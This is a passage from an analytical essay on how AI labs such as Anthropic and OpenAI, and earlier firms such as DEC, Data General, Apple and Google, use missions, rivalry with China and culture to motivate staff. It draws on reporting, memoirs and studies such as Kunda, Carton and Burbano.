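It is much less clear what companies told their own staff. In all of Transformer's examples, the speaker was addressing governments, voters or the public. Employees certainly know the argument, because they read their chief executives' essays and watch the hearings, and Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, has remarked on paranoia about China. But this doesn't show that managers give the argument as a reason to shorten a test. People who infer that lab employees work late because of China are relying mostly on speeches meant for US policymakers.

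### What a foreign rival does inside a company

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI proposes delaying a model by two months. If the delay would let Anthropic sign up more customers, colleagues may not mind much, since they have friends at Anthropic and might work there one day. If it would let an authoritarian government get ahead, the researcher seems to be asking colleagues to put their country at risk. In the formal race model, enmity has gone up although nobody's position has changed. The claim that a foreign rival will get ahead is also harder for staff to check, since engineers in San Francisco hear plenty of gossip about the lab down the road and probably much less about one in Beijing.

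American politics shows more clearly how restraint can come to look disloyal. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI rules, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said that Chinese propaganda was aimed at stopping Americans from building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". That summer OpenAI reported that people in China had used its models for apparent influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, took this as proof that Beijing was interfering in the argument over data centres. The operations may well be real, but people can oppose a data centre near their homes without being influenced by Beijing.

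Advocates of caution in China, like those in the United States, have to explain why they are not helping the rival country. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing sees American calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Chinese developers dismiss the American alarm as hypocrisy, according to *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"; Lin, 2026).

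A foreign rival also gives domestic competitors a common enemy. In the 1980s this led companies to do research together at MCC. Today's labs have not joined forces on research in this way, but they campaign alongside their investors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

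Employees may find a common foreign rival easier to accept than the competitors they actually face. Someone who doubts that the world needs another chatbot from San Francisco may still believe that it needs an American one. A common rival may also make employees less uncomfortable that several labs, each convinced that it is the responsible one, are putting pressure on one another. There is little direct evidence for any of this.

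### Objections to the China framing

Some scholars object to the comparison with the space race. They say it treats technology as a contest that only one country can win, although a medical discovery in Shanghai could also help patients in Ohio. They add that it puts pressure on governments to regulate less and to prioritise advanced technology over social problems.

*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) criticises the racial rhetoric in talk of an AI arms race. "Yellow peril" is an old phrase for the threat East Asian peoples supposedly posed to the West, and some Americans spoke of Japan in similar terms in the 1980s. Such rhetoric matters inside the labs because many of their researchers were born in China. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) describes the rivalry as increasingly a contest over researchers and engineers, and a company that talks about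 China as a menace could put off some of the people it is trying to hire.

A third complaint is that the framing produces its own evidence. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares what officials and internet users in the US and China wrote about DeepSeek's R1 model. After its release in January 2025, American politicians talked of a new "Sputnik moment". DeepSeek had trained the model on a weaker chip that Nvidia designed so that it could sell to China under US export controls. American officials concluded that the controls were leaking and needed tightening, while Chinese state media concluded that they had failed and only forced Chinese firms to innovate. The public was less excited. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. Had the model been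 poor, American officials could presumably have said that the controls were working, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the controls.

The objection most relevant to the labs is that China's government may not be in the race they describe. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers and companies are mostly running several different AI races, including one for efficiency. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall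 and colleagues quote, goes further, calling the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

That goes a little too far. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said that they want to build AGI, although they have much less money than American labs. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. One point in favour of the investigation's critical stance is that its reporters were partly criticising their own backer. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded research groups that, according to the investigation, shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China.

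### How close Chinese models are

A review by He and Heeks of the "AI cold war" literature found critics who thought the narrative exaggerated China's capabilities. That criticism is much less convincing now, though estimates of how far China still trails vary considerably by source.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was comparable to models only two months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some were not public, so no developer could have trained a model on those questions. On a mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and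 GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. In a broader ranking of text models it finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and cost 40% less. It did less well in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which American and British government testers published a week later. On average it got to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, whereas the best American models did so about 20 times. These tests were preliminary and covered only hacking, which is one of the AI abilities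 that governments worry about most.

By autumn most estimates of China's lag behind the US had settled at several months. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) gave the usual Western figure as around six months. Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the smallest on record. That figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from a state newspaper, but it does not contradict the others. Scores bunch together when the best models can answer nearly every question on a test, so a few percentage points can represent months of work.

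The best argument for the framing is that, for a lab deciding whether to slow down, it may not matter whether Beijing wants superintelligence. A company like Moonshot that only wanted customers would still keep improving its models, and it might draw level if the American labs stopped for six months. Volz and Metz also report that both governments see AI as decisive for military and economic advantage, even if they do not share the same ultimate goal.

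How quickly Chinese companies would catch up during an American pause depends on how much they are learning from the Americans. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and others of *distillation*, in this case training their own models on millions of exchanges with American ones. Axios adds that Chinese firms have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smugglers. A pause would slow Chinese firms too, once they had absorbed what was already available, if much of their speed comes from copying, but it would give away the lead if most of it comes from their own research. Outsiders don't know how much comes from each, and the labs that make the accusation have an interest in the answer.

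### Comparing the two alarms

In both episodes, the people raising the alarm were among those who knew most about the technology and had most to gain from a response. Feigenbaum was a leading researcher with companies in the field. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired the commission that warned Congress about China in 2021, and many of its members were industry insiders. This is hard to avoid, because few people without a stake in AI understand it well enough to raise an alarm, but it means that expertise alone is a poor reason to trust a warning.

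The benefits of warning about a foreign rival have changed more. In the 1980s researchers received public money, and companies received permission to cooperate. AI companies now seek money and contracts too, but they also cite the foreign rival when opposing safety rules, which hardly existed for AI in 1983. If the alarm about Japan was mistaken, the United States wasted some research money, though the spending also produced early work on driverless cars. A mistaken alarm about China could do more harm if it persuades companies to release dangerous systems before understanding them.

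The Japanese threat was also harder to assess. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out, the Fifth Generation project was about a year old, so readers had only a plan to judge. The plan had a numerical target and a deadline, so people could eventually check whether it had succeeded, but only after the United States had spent its billion dollars. Chinese models already exist, and their makers often let anyone download them. CAISI could run DeepSeek's model itself and publish a result within weeks. The false alarm about Japan is therefore weak evidence that the alarm about China is also false.

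An employee can check the claim that China is six months behind by looking up test results, but has no similar way to check the claim that China would never agree to slow down. The American and Chinese governments could test the second claim by making each other offers. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026, though Volz and Metz found little expectation of a serious agreement. In November, Liu and Widder reported that the two leaders were about to meet again in Shenzhen.

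## How earlier technology firms used a mission to manage staff

Long before AI labs existed, technology firms got engineers to work extremely hard by telling them what the work was for. Researchers and journalists spent months inside some of those firms, so there is better evidence of the effects of such talk there than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

These firms practised normative control, managing staff through their beliefs and feelings about the work. Grugulis, Dundon and Wilkinson (2000), in *Cultural Control and the "Culture Manager"*, quote the sociologist Gideon Kunda, who describes it as an exchange of symbolic rewards for "a moral orientation to the organisation". This suits employers whose staff do complicated work that is hard to inspect. For example, a manager cannot tell whether an engineer is about to solve a problem just by watching.

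### Half-believing at "Tech"

*Engineering Culture* (Kunda, 1987), a doctoral thesis that became a well-known book, describes the engineering division of a large American computer company that Kunda called Tech. Readers generally take Tech to be Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a Massachusetts firm that was for a time second in size only to IBM. Kunda spent about a year there in the mid-1980s, watching both the people who promoted the company's culture and the engineers who were supposed to absorb it.

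Tech had grown from a couple of hundred employees to tens of thousands, and its managers wanted to pass on what they thought had made it succeed. Talking About Organizations' *Engineered Culture and Normative Control* summarises this as hard work, sacrifice and belief in the company. Managers carefully staged leaders' speeches, trained specialists in the culture and regularly published material about it. "Do what's right" was a favourite slogan. At workshops for new engineers, instructors had participants describe the culture in their own words. Kunda treated such occasions as rituals. Someone who has repeated the company's beliefs in front of colleagues finds it awkward to disown them later, and colleagues put pressure on anyone who sounds resentful.

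One manager told Kunda that you couldn't make engineers do anything, so they had to want to. Ideally they would "have the religion and not know how they ever got it". Tech told its engineers to manage themselves, and they largely did, but it rewarded them for using that freedom to work a great deal.

The engineers joked about the official talk. In a comment printed with Temple University Press' *Engineering Culture*, the sociologist W. Richard Scott says that the culture affected employees even though they often knew that managers were manipulating them and kept a mental distance. The Sloan Management Review, in a notice that the bookseller Fishpond reprints, found irony everywhere at Tech but concluded that "the culture undermines itself". Scott's reading seems to fit the engineers' behaviour better, since people who mocked the slogans still worked late. The jokes may even have helped the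 company by letting people feel independent without resisting. *Managers as lazy, stupid careerists?* raises a similar possibility about a group of software engineers who despised corporations and thought their own managers incompetent. In rebelling, they may have been playing a part that management assigned them.

Burnout was an ordinary topic of conversation at Tech. Engineers who set their own hours had no boss to blame for them, and those who had devoted themselves entirely to a project had little else to rely on when it failed. The economist Michael Piore, also quoted by Temple University Press, points out that the system harmed people who became overcommitted to it and, in a different way, workers who never got the autonomy.

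Companies can use normative control without a grand purpose. Grugulis and her colleagues studied a software consultancy, mostly based in Manchester, with about 150 staff and a culture statement that began "Have fun and enjoy work". It employed a "culture manager", with a budget of £250,000 in the year they describe, who organised weekends away, pub nights and a barge trip, often in fancy dress. Staff attended in their own time. Attendance was officially voluntary, but the company expected them to want to come and to enjoy themselves. In a survey, 89% said that they were fully committed to the firm. Interesting work, good pay and the company's fast growth also gave them reasons to be committed. Grugulis and her colleagues concluded that recruitment, pay and job design mattered at least as much as culture. These factors may also help explain long hours that are credited to a mission.

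### Data General's race

Three engineers who had left DEC, and one from another company, founded Data General in 1968. The company did not claim to be saving anyone. *The Soul of an Old Machine*, from The Chip Letter, quotes an advertisement in which the company's president, Ed de Castro, introduced it as "the richest small computer company in history". About ten years later, the journalist Tracy Kidder watched some of its engineers build a computer and wrote a bestseller about them, *The Soul of a New Machine* (1981).

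Data General meant its computer, code-named Eagle, to halt DEC's advance, according to Communications of the ACM's *The Immortal Soul of an Old Machine*. Eagle's engineers also had rivals within the company, a group in North Carolina that had been given the official new-computer project. Top management had put its resources behind that group, according to The Millions' *The Soul of a New Machine by Tracy Kidder* (2006). Tom West, a manager who stayed in Massachusetts, built Eagle with about two dozen men and one woman, working essentially in secret in a dull basement (Harris, 2017). The "Hardy Boys" designed the hardware, and the "Microkids", many of them just out of university, wrote the microcode, the lowest-level instructions that control a processor's circuits.

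Kidder describes an unofficial ritual called signing up. An engineer who signed up for Eagle agreed to do whatever the project needed, including giving up family, friends and hobbies for as long as it took. The engineers did not expect large bonuses, and few people in the company knew about their work. West compared the reward to pinball, where the prize for winning is another game. One exhausted engineer left a note on his terminal saying he was off to a commune in Vermont and would deal with "no unit of time shorter than a season". The hackers' dictionary repeats the story in its entry on *The Soul of a New Machine*.

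So a race can get people to work evenings without anyone claiming that civilisation depends on it. The Eagle engineers had rivals down the hall, a hard technical problem and colleagues they didn't want to let down, and that was enough. The sociologist Seán Ó Riain found something similar among later software workers. According to Management Issues' *High-Tech Workplace or Modern Day Satanic Mill*, managers supervised them lightly, but peer pressure and deadlines drove them hard. Kidder's account is only one case, and a flattering one. Communications of the ACM credits him with making engineers seem pure and noble, and he might have written a sadder book if Eagle had failed.

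Data General's race could not give the engineers a reason to think the machine mattered once it was finished, and the team soon broke up. Nobody could have told an engineer who quit that he was letting down humanity, either.

### Apple, Google and Facebook in their own words

Steve Jobs, who ran the team that built Apple's Macintosh in the early 1980s, promised its members that they would make an "insanely great" computer and change the world with it. He also treated them as artists, and Apple moulded their signatures into the inside of the case, where hardly any customer would see them. In return he wanted nearly all of their time. The division's finance staff gave the team sweatshirts that read "90 HRS/WK AND LOVING IT". After the hardware designer Burrell Smith quit in 1985, he taped over the 9 on his so that it read "0 HRS/WK".

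Andy Hertzfeld, who wrote much of the Macintosh's system software, says Jobs tried to persuade a colleague, Larry Kenyon, to make the computer start faster. Jobs said that if five million people used a Macintosh every day, saving ten seconds at each start would add up to dozens of lifetimes a year, so Kenyon would be saving a dozen lives. (The total would be seven or eight lifetimes.) Hertzfeld says the programmers found this funny but were keen to make the machine faster anyway. Like Kunda's engineers, they laughed at the pitch but still did the work, and they cut the start time by more than ten seconds.

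Jobs also gave the team enemies. He told them it was better to be a pirate than to join the navy, and the navy in practice meant the rest of Apple. At a sales meeting in 1983 he asked whether IBM would dominate "the entire information age" and whether George Orwell had been right about 1984. Much as AI executives do now, he presented a race between companies as a turning point in history, though the race was only over computer sales.

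Google's stated mission was to organise the world's information and make it "universally accessible and useful". When the company sold shares to the public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote to investors that talented people came to Google "because we empower them to change the world". They also mentioned benefits such as free meals, doctors and washing machines. They encouraged employees to spend 20% of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit Google, but "in addition to their regular projects", so this well-known perk may also have meant extra work.

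Paul Buchheit, the Google engineer who created Gmail, suggested the slogan "Don't be evil" at a meeting about corporate values, partly because he thought it would be hard to remove once adopted. In the 2004 letter, Page and Brin used it to explain why Google would give up some short-term gains to do good things for the world. Google's code of conduct later paired the slogan with an instruction to speak up about anything that did not seem right. Employees were therefore supposed to use their moral judgement at work, and managers could not be sure what they would conclude.

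Mark Zuckerberg began his 2012 letter to investors, written before Facebook went public, by saying that Facebook was not originally created to be a company. He said it had a social mission, "to make the world more open and connected", and compared its potential effects with those of the printing press and television. "We don't build services to make money; we make money to build better services," he wrote. He also acknowledged that employees expected to get rich. When Facebook gave them shares, it had promised to work hard to make the shares valuable, and going public was a way of keeping that promise.

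In the letter, Zuckerberg asked for speed. He described a "Hacker Way" of releasing things quickly and improving them afterwards, and repeated the company motto "Move fast and break things", reasoning that people who never break anything are probably going too slowly. He argued that most growing companies fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. If connecting people is a social good, a delay deprives somebody of it, and caution starts to look like a failure to help. A senior Facebook executive took this reasoning much further in a 2016 memo about growth.

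Google's and Facebook's founders wrote their letters for prospective investors. The letters show what the founders offered, but not how many engineers believed them. Hertzfeld's recollections of Apple are better evidence of what staff thought, though he wrote them some twenty years later, after the product he described had become famous.

### Connecting a small job to a large purpose

A company's mission does not reliably inspire its employees. Carton (2018), in *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon*, cites a survey across nine organisations in which leaders' talk of ultimate aims sometimes left employees thinking less of their work. He argues that this happens because grand, timeless aims, though the most meaningful, have the least in common with daily work and can even make it feel more trivial by comparison. An employee of the accounting firm KPMG, for example, struggled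 to see how his deadlines served the company's mission of "turning knowledge into value".

Carton chose NASA in the 1960s as a case in which people had made the connection. He read about 60 long compilations of NASA documents, 95 published interviews and hundreds of pages in archives in Houston, among other material, and sorted passages by what leaders said and how employees described their work. Two assistants independently sorted a sample of 60 passages and mostly agreed with him.

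Carton found that NASA's leaders, President Kennedy above all, took four steps. They first cut the agency's three broad aims to one, advancing science by exploring the solar system. Next, they focused attention on a concrete goal with a deadline, landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Third, they set only three big milestones, the Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programmes, which were enough to make a landing seem possible but too few to distract people from it. Finally, they tied the abstract aim to the physical place, as when Kennedy said of the Moon that "new hopes for knowledge and peace are there". Employees started to describe their jobs by saying "we're putting a man on the moon". The janitor in Carton's title probably never existed, but Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that Carton found real employees saying similar things.

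Carton's account of how a purpose reaches ordinary employees is persuasive, but it does not establish cause and effect. He could not compare NASA with a similar agency whose president gave less effective speeches. He relied largely on what employees thought had motivated them, often in hindsight. He acknowledges that the Cold War may have shaped the case and that employees who had bad experiences are hard to find in the records of a successful programme.

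Carton gives the Cold War too little weight. He says that Kennedy dropped pre-eminence over the Soviet Union as a direct aim in favour of science. But in a White House meeting that Kennedy secretly recorded in November 1962, he told NASA's head that everything ought to be tied to reaching the Moon ahead of the Russians, and added, "I'm not that interested in space." Employees knew they were racing the Russians. Their sense of purpose may have owed as much to that competition as to exploring the solar system, and Carton's method cannot separate the two motives.

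If Carton is right about the steps, talk of AGI should do little to motivate an engineer who spends the week repairing a data pipeline unless somebody explains how the repair contributes to AGI. A target with a deadline, such as OpenAI's hope of having an automated researcher by March 2028, is closer to what Kennedy offered. Jobs's calculation about lifetimes was a cruder attempt at the same thing.

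### What people will give up

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) chose at random which workers heard about an employer's good works, so her results give stronger evidence about causes. In her first experiment, she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do tiny tasks for small payments. Only some workers read about the company's donations to charity. All the workers then stated the lowest payment, from nothing to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute job interpreting an image. She then picked a payment at random and hired only those who had said they would accept it, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

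Burbano analysed 434 workers in her first experiment. Those who had not read the message about the employer's social responsibility asked for 15.8 cents on average, and those who had read it asked for 14.0. She puts the reduction at about 12%, which was only marginally significant. The effect was much larger among the best workers, those with perfect approval ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than the others, and the message removed about 6 cents of that difference. In her second experiment, a real start-up advertised on Elance, a freelancing site where jobs typically paid hundreds of dollars. Applicants who learned about the start-up's social responsibility bid 44% less for the same work.

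A related working paper by Burbano (2014) found that workers who knew of such a programme were also more willing to do extra unpaid tasks. In her ARCS summary of the wage experiments, *Can Companies Pay Less by Doing Good*, she writes that a firm could do well by doing good "by paying workers less".

These effects are causal, but they concern people deciding whether to take a short job from a stranger. How far they apply to an engineer choosing between AI labs depends partly on why they occurred. The first experiment suggested that workers took the donations as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. Such a sign should matter less to an engineer who can ask a friend at the lab what it is like to work there. On the other hand, someone who is already rich can more easily afford to turn down money for a cause. The effect may well run in the same direction for engineers, but there is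 no good reason to expect the same 44%. High salaries at the labs don't show whether a mission lowers the pay people demand, because we don't know what the same people would have demanded from a company without one. Burbano tested news of charitable giving by ordinary firms, not a claim that the product itself would save or destroy the world, or that a rival was about to build it first.

She measured what people ask for before they start. Research on zookeepers, who do dirty and sometimes dangerous work for low pay, helps show what happens to those who stay. Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The Call of the Wild*, interviewed American zookeepers and found that many regarded the job as a calling, close to a duty they had been born for. They then tested ideas from the interviews by surveying keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada.

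Zookeepers with a strong sense of calling found more meaning in their work and identified with it more. They were also more likely to see it as a moral duty and to sacrifice pay, comfort and their own time for it. An employer could exploit this, since people who feel morally obliged to do a job are in a poor position to bargain. But these keepers also held their zoo to a higher standard. Someone who has given up a decent income to look after animals will be quicker to notice and resent managers who seem to care less about them.

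The survey shows that these attitudes go together, but not that a calling causes the sacrifices. Accepting low pay for years may lead people to describe their job as a calling. Talk from the zoo's managers may also have had little effect on their sense of calling, since many people want to work with animals long before they meet an employer. The sacrifice of pay is least likely to carry over to AI labs, where people can follow a calling and earn a fortune. Sacrifices of time and the higher standard are more likely to carry over. Thompson thought the findings were relevant beyond zoos. "At any organization with a strong set of values," he said, according to BYU News' *BYU Researcher Finds Meaningful Work Often Requires Sacrifices*, a sense of calling "can complicate things."

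### Whether this is manipulation

Academics disagreed about strong company cultures when Kunda wrote *Engineering Culture*. Some repeated the companies' claim that a strong culture led employees to high performance and personal fulfilment. Others thought this claim disguised a tyrannical attempt to shape employees' minds and hearts. Someone who holds the second view can cite the Tech manager who wanted engineers to get religion without knowing how they got it, and Burbano's remark about paying workers less.

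People want their work to mean something and are often right to choose it for that reason. Carton notes that for decades employees have rated meaningfulness above income, job security and promotion. People may say this partly because it sounds good, but Burbano's workers did give up some money, though not much. Many engineers also know what they are getting into. Carl Alsing, who recruited the Microkids, warned applicants that the hours would be very long, and those he hired found that attractive. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill read Kidder's book as an undergraduate, including its account of the overwork, and says it inspired the course he took in life, so it would be condescending to tell him that Data General had tricked him.

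This reply is convincing to the extent that the choice is an informed one. Alsing was honest about the hours, but West's managers joked about "mushroom management", which meant keeping the young engineers in the dark. The Microkids knew little about the company politics that made their deadline urgent. The Macintosh sweatshirts hid nothing. The culture manager's parties in Manchester are harder to judge, because everyone could see what they were for, but a new employee could not easily stay at home.

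An employee's consent to long hours can also become outdated. A 22-year-old with no family may happily sign up for a year of late nights, but ten years later may have children, unvested shares and no friends outside the company. Well-paid engineers can still leave more easily than zookeepers, which makes it harder to call them victims. But leaving for an easier job feels like desertion to someone who has come to see the work as a moral duty, so the freedom to leave is worth less to them.

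## What AI labs tell their staff about the stakes

Anthropic begins conveying its beliefs at the job interview, whereas at Tech, the computer company Kunda studied, new engineers learned the company's beliefs at workshops after they had joined. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, every Anthropic candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee picked for the task. One applicant, who spoke anonymously, remembered being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered only a general question about safety and revenue, perhaps because interviewers have suggested questions but no full script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced.

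Two former employees told Mills that interviewers did not always ask the stock question. Posts on Blind, an anonymous site where people discuss their employers, suggest that they were asking it by 2025. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says the company has held culture interviews since it was founded. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that even applicants for back-office jobs had to go through one. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reprints parts of the Post's report, including a text in which a hiring manager described the interview to an unsuccessful candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

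The stock question is a weak test of motives. Someone who wants the job for the money can guess the right answer, especially after paying thousands of dollars for interview coaching, as some candidates do. A person on Blind reported saying honestly that worthless stock would make them unhappy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The question may therefore count against candid people more often than greedy ones. It could have more effect on those who pass. They may find it awkward to complain if Anthropic later turns down a profitable contract, because they told a future colleague they would accept their stock becoming worthless.

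A pledge to give money away is harder to fake than a statement about the stakes. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that a recruiter asked him in 2022 whether he would like to pledge to give away two-thirds of his equity, and added that all the co-founders had. He could not tell whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes.

According to a single unnamed source, Dario Amodei worries that newer employees are joining Anthropic for the wrong reasons. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, found the worry unsurprising at a company that pays some of the best salaries in the business. The headline is a joke and does not quote Amodei.

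### Amodei's talks and memos

Amodei has said that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture. Every two weeks he talks to the company for an hour about products, the AI industry and geopolitics, working from a three- or four-page document. Staff call this the Dario Vision Quest, a name he resisted at first because it sounded psychedelic. Between talks he answers questions and posts his thoughts on Slack. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Amodei said he wants a reputation for telling employees the truth and avoiding "corpo speak". He believes this has convinced employees that the leadership is sincere about the mission and that their colleagues are there for the right reasons.

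Amodei is not a neutral judge of that, but the Post's reporters heard something similar from more than a dozen people familiar with the company, including several current and former employees. Most of them were anonymous. They described a workplace where staff, who call themselves Ants, feel that they are working with the smartest people on the world's most urgent problems. A former employee who left in 2026 was more critical, saying that people at Anthropic "put on our capes" and assume that acquiring power is responsible because they will use it responsibly. Former employees may caricature a company, but this one agrees with Amodei that employees believe in the mission.

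The Post lists three beliefs that people inside Anthropic treat as obvious: that AI surpassing humans is inevitable, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Anthropic's model Claude might be conscious. The second belief is better evidence than executives' speeches in Washington that lab employees hear the argument about China at work, although it does not show a manager using it to hurry anyone. The belief in inevitability may be the most comforting, because an employee who thinks powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does can consider who should build it without asking whether anyone should. Amodei repeated this belief in a 38-page essay in January 2026, previewed by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), in which he called the period ahead "both turbulent and inevitable".

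Court records are the best evidence of what Amodei told staff early on, because they don't depend on anyone's memory. In a 2022 internal memo, he put the chance that AGI would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity" at 20 to 30%. He added that truly capable AI "seems more powerful/dangerous than nuclear weapons". Anthropic had not yet released a product, so he can't have written this to impress customers, though he may have wanted to motivate his staff.

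Amodei also talks this way to investors. At a private meeting with investors and advisers in early 2026, a director suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, such as drug discovery. Amodei refused, saying that companies used to do that but this time the question was more existential. During the World Cup that summer, Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones. One investor described Amodei as more of a religious leader than a chief executive. These stories come from anonymous sources in a profile by The Information, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese translation as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026).

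Amodei's consistency is some evidence of his sincerity, but it may have required little sacrifice. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's safety work also made its models more reliable and controllable, which business customers like. It described his January essay as a marketing message as well as a prophecy, but added that this did not make him insincere.

According to The Information's profile, Amodei has long feared that Sam Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI, and some people at Anthropic joke that he is deranged on the subject. This is enmity in the terms of the race models, and employees hear it from Amodei, who also warns them about extinction.

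### Working among believers

Vendrov's memoir is useful because he signed it and describes ordinary days. He worked in a junior job at Anthropic from October 2022 to May 2023, starting when about 40 people worked in a cramped office in San Francisco's financial district. He warns that he wrote little down at the time, that he gives only the gist of conversations, and that he remembers emotional moments best.

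At lunch one day, someone said, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk", meaning existential risk, the danger that humanity will be destroyed or permanently crippled. A teammate replied that some of them were there because the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the subject changed. Nobody rebuked the teammate, but a newcomer at the table would have learned that worry about x-risk was the respectable reason for being there.

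On another occasion the company surprised its staff with a sushi chef. The next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that this had set the wrong tone, because they weren't there to get rich, and that he would have preferred "rice and beans". Google's founders had boasted to investors about their free meals. At Anthropic, at least one founder thought that luxury would weaken people's sense of why they had come. (The kitchen did stock what Vendrov considers the best croissants in the country.)

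Vendrov's motivation faded within weeks. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would use its models for good, but found that his superiors had already made most of those decisions. The company planned to automate customer support to bring in revenue, which would help it raise money for bigger models and more research. Like Carton's NASA employees, Vendrov could see how his job led to the larger purpose, but this didn't motivate him, because he doubted that the research would make powerful AI safe. His colleagues were brilliant and their arguments persuasive, so he attributed his doubts to his weakness for grand theories.

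Vendrov was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI when an Anthropic co-founder said that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely, and that he spoke to them regularly and had their trust. Looking back, Vendrov thinks that was when he decided to join Anthropic, though the co-founder's appeal had not been about extinction. People may want to be near those who will make the big decisions as much as they want to prevent a disaster.

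Comparisons with the atomic bomb appeal to staff because they present the work as both dangerous and something governments will care about. At one of Anthropic's all-hands meetings, an FBI agent told employees that foreign intelligence agencies were probably targeting them already. The comparison also makes secrecy seem natural and gives a small group of scientists a central part in history. But someone who takes it literally might wonder why a private company is building AI at all.

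### OpenAI's mission and its product

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote after leaving that the company had "started like Los Alamos", as a group of scientists and tinkerers at the cutting edge. He wrote that the group then accidentally produced the most viral consumer app in history, and later wanted to sell to governments and businesses as well (quoted in Willison, 2025).

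By the time he arrived, the stakes people discussed were mostly more practical. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* reports that he saw more work on hate speech, self-harm, political manipulation and bioweapons than on an intelligence explosion or AI that seeks power. He found OpenAI "a more serious place than you might expect". Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI* connects this partly to the company's 500 million weekly users, a reason for seriousness that doesn't depend on any theory about superintelligence.

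French-Owen worked on a coding product, so he may have missed conversations that researchers were having. OpenAI also divided information between Slack workspaces, and he sometimes learned company news from the press. His account therefore covers less than Vendrov's, which came from an office of 40.

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) gives more attention to OpenAI's leaders. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) cites it for Altman's description of companies as religions and for co-founder Ilya Sutskever's redefinition of the "open" in OpenAI as openness in spirit. Leaders who can reinterpret a mission in this way can keep it through changes of plan that would otherwise look like broken promises.

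According to The Information's profile, Amodei's safety team at OpenAI worried that GPT-3, a language model the company had not yet started training, might reach AGI. Their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. The delay suggests that some people at OpenAI believed what they were saying. But GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI when it appeared in 2020, which suggests they could be badly wrong about timing.

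OpenAI's leaders have recently sounded more alarmed in public. In April 2026 a man firebombed Altman's house, and within hours Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". In his September essay for OpenAI, Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and worried that no one was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising so fast. Employees read these statements too, but no account has emerged of Altman or Pachocki talking to staff about the stakes as regularly as Amodei does.

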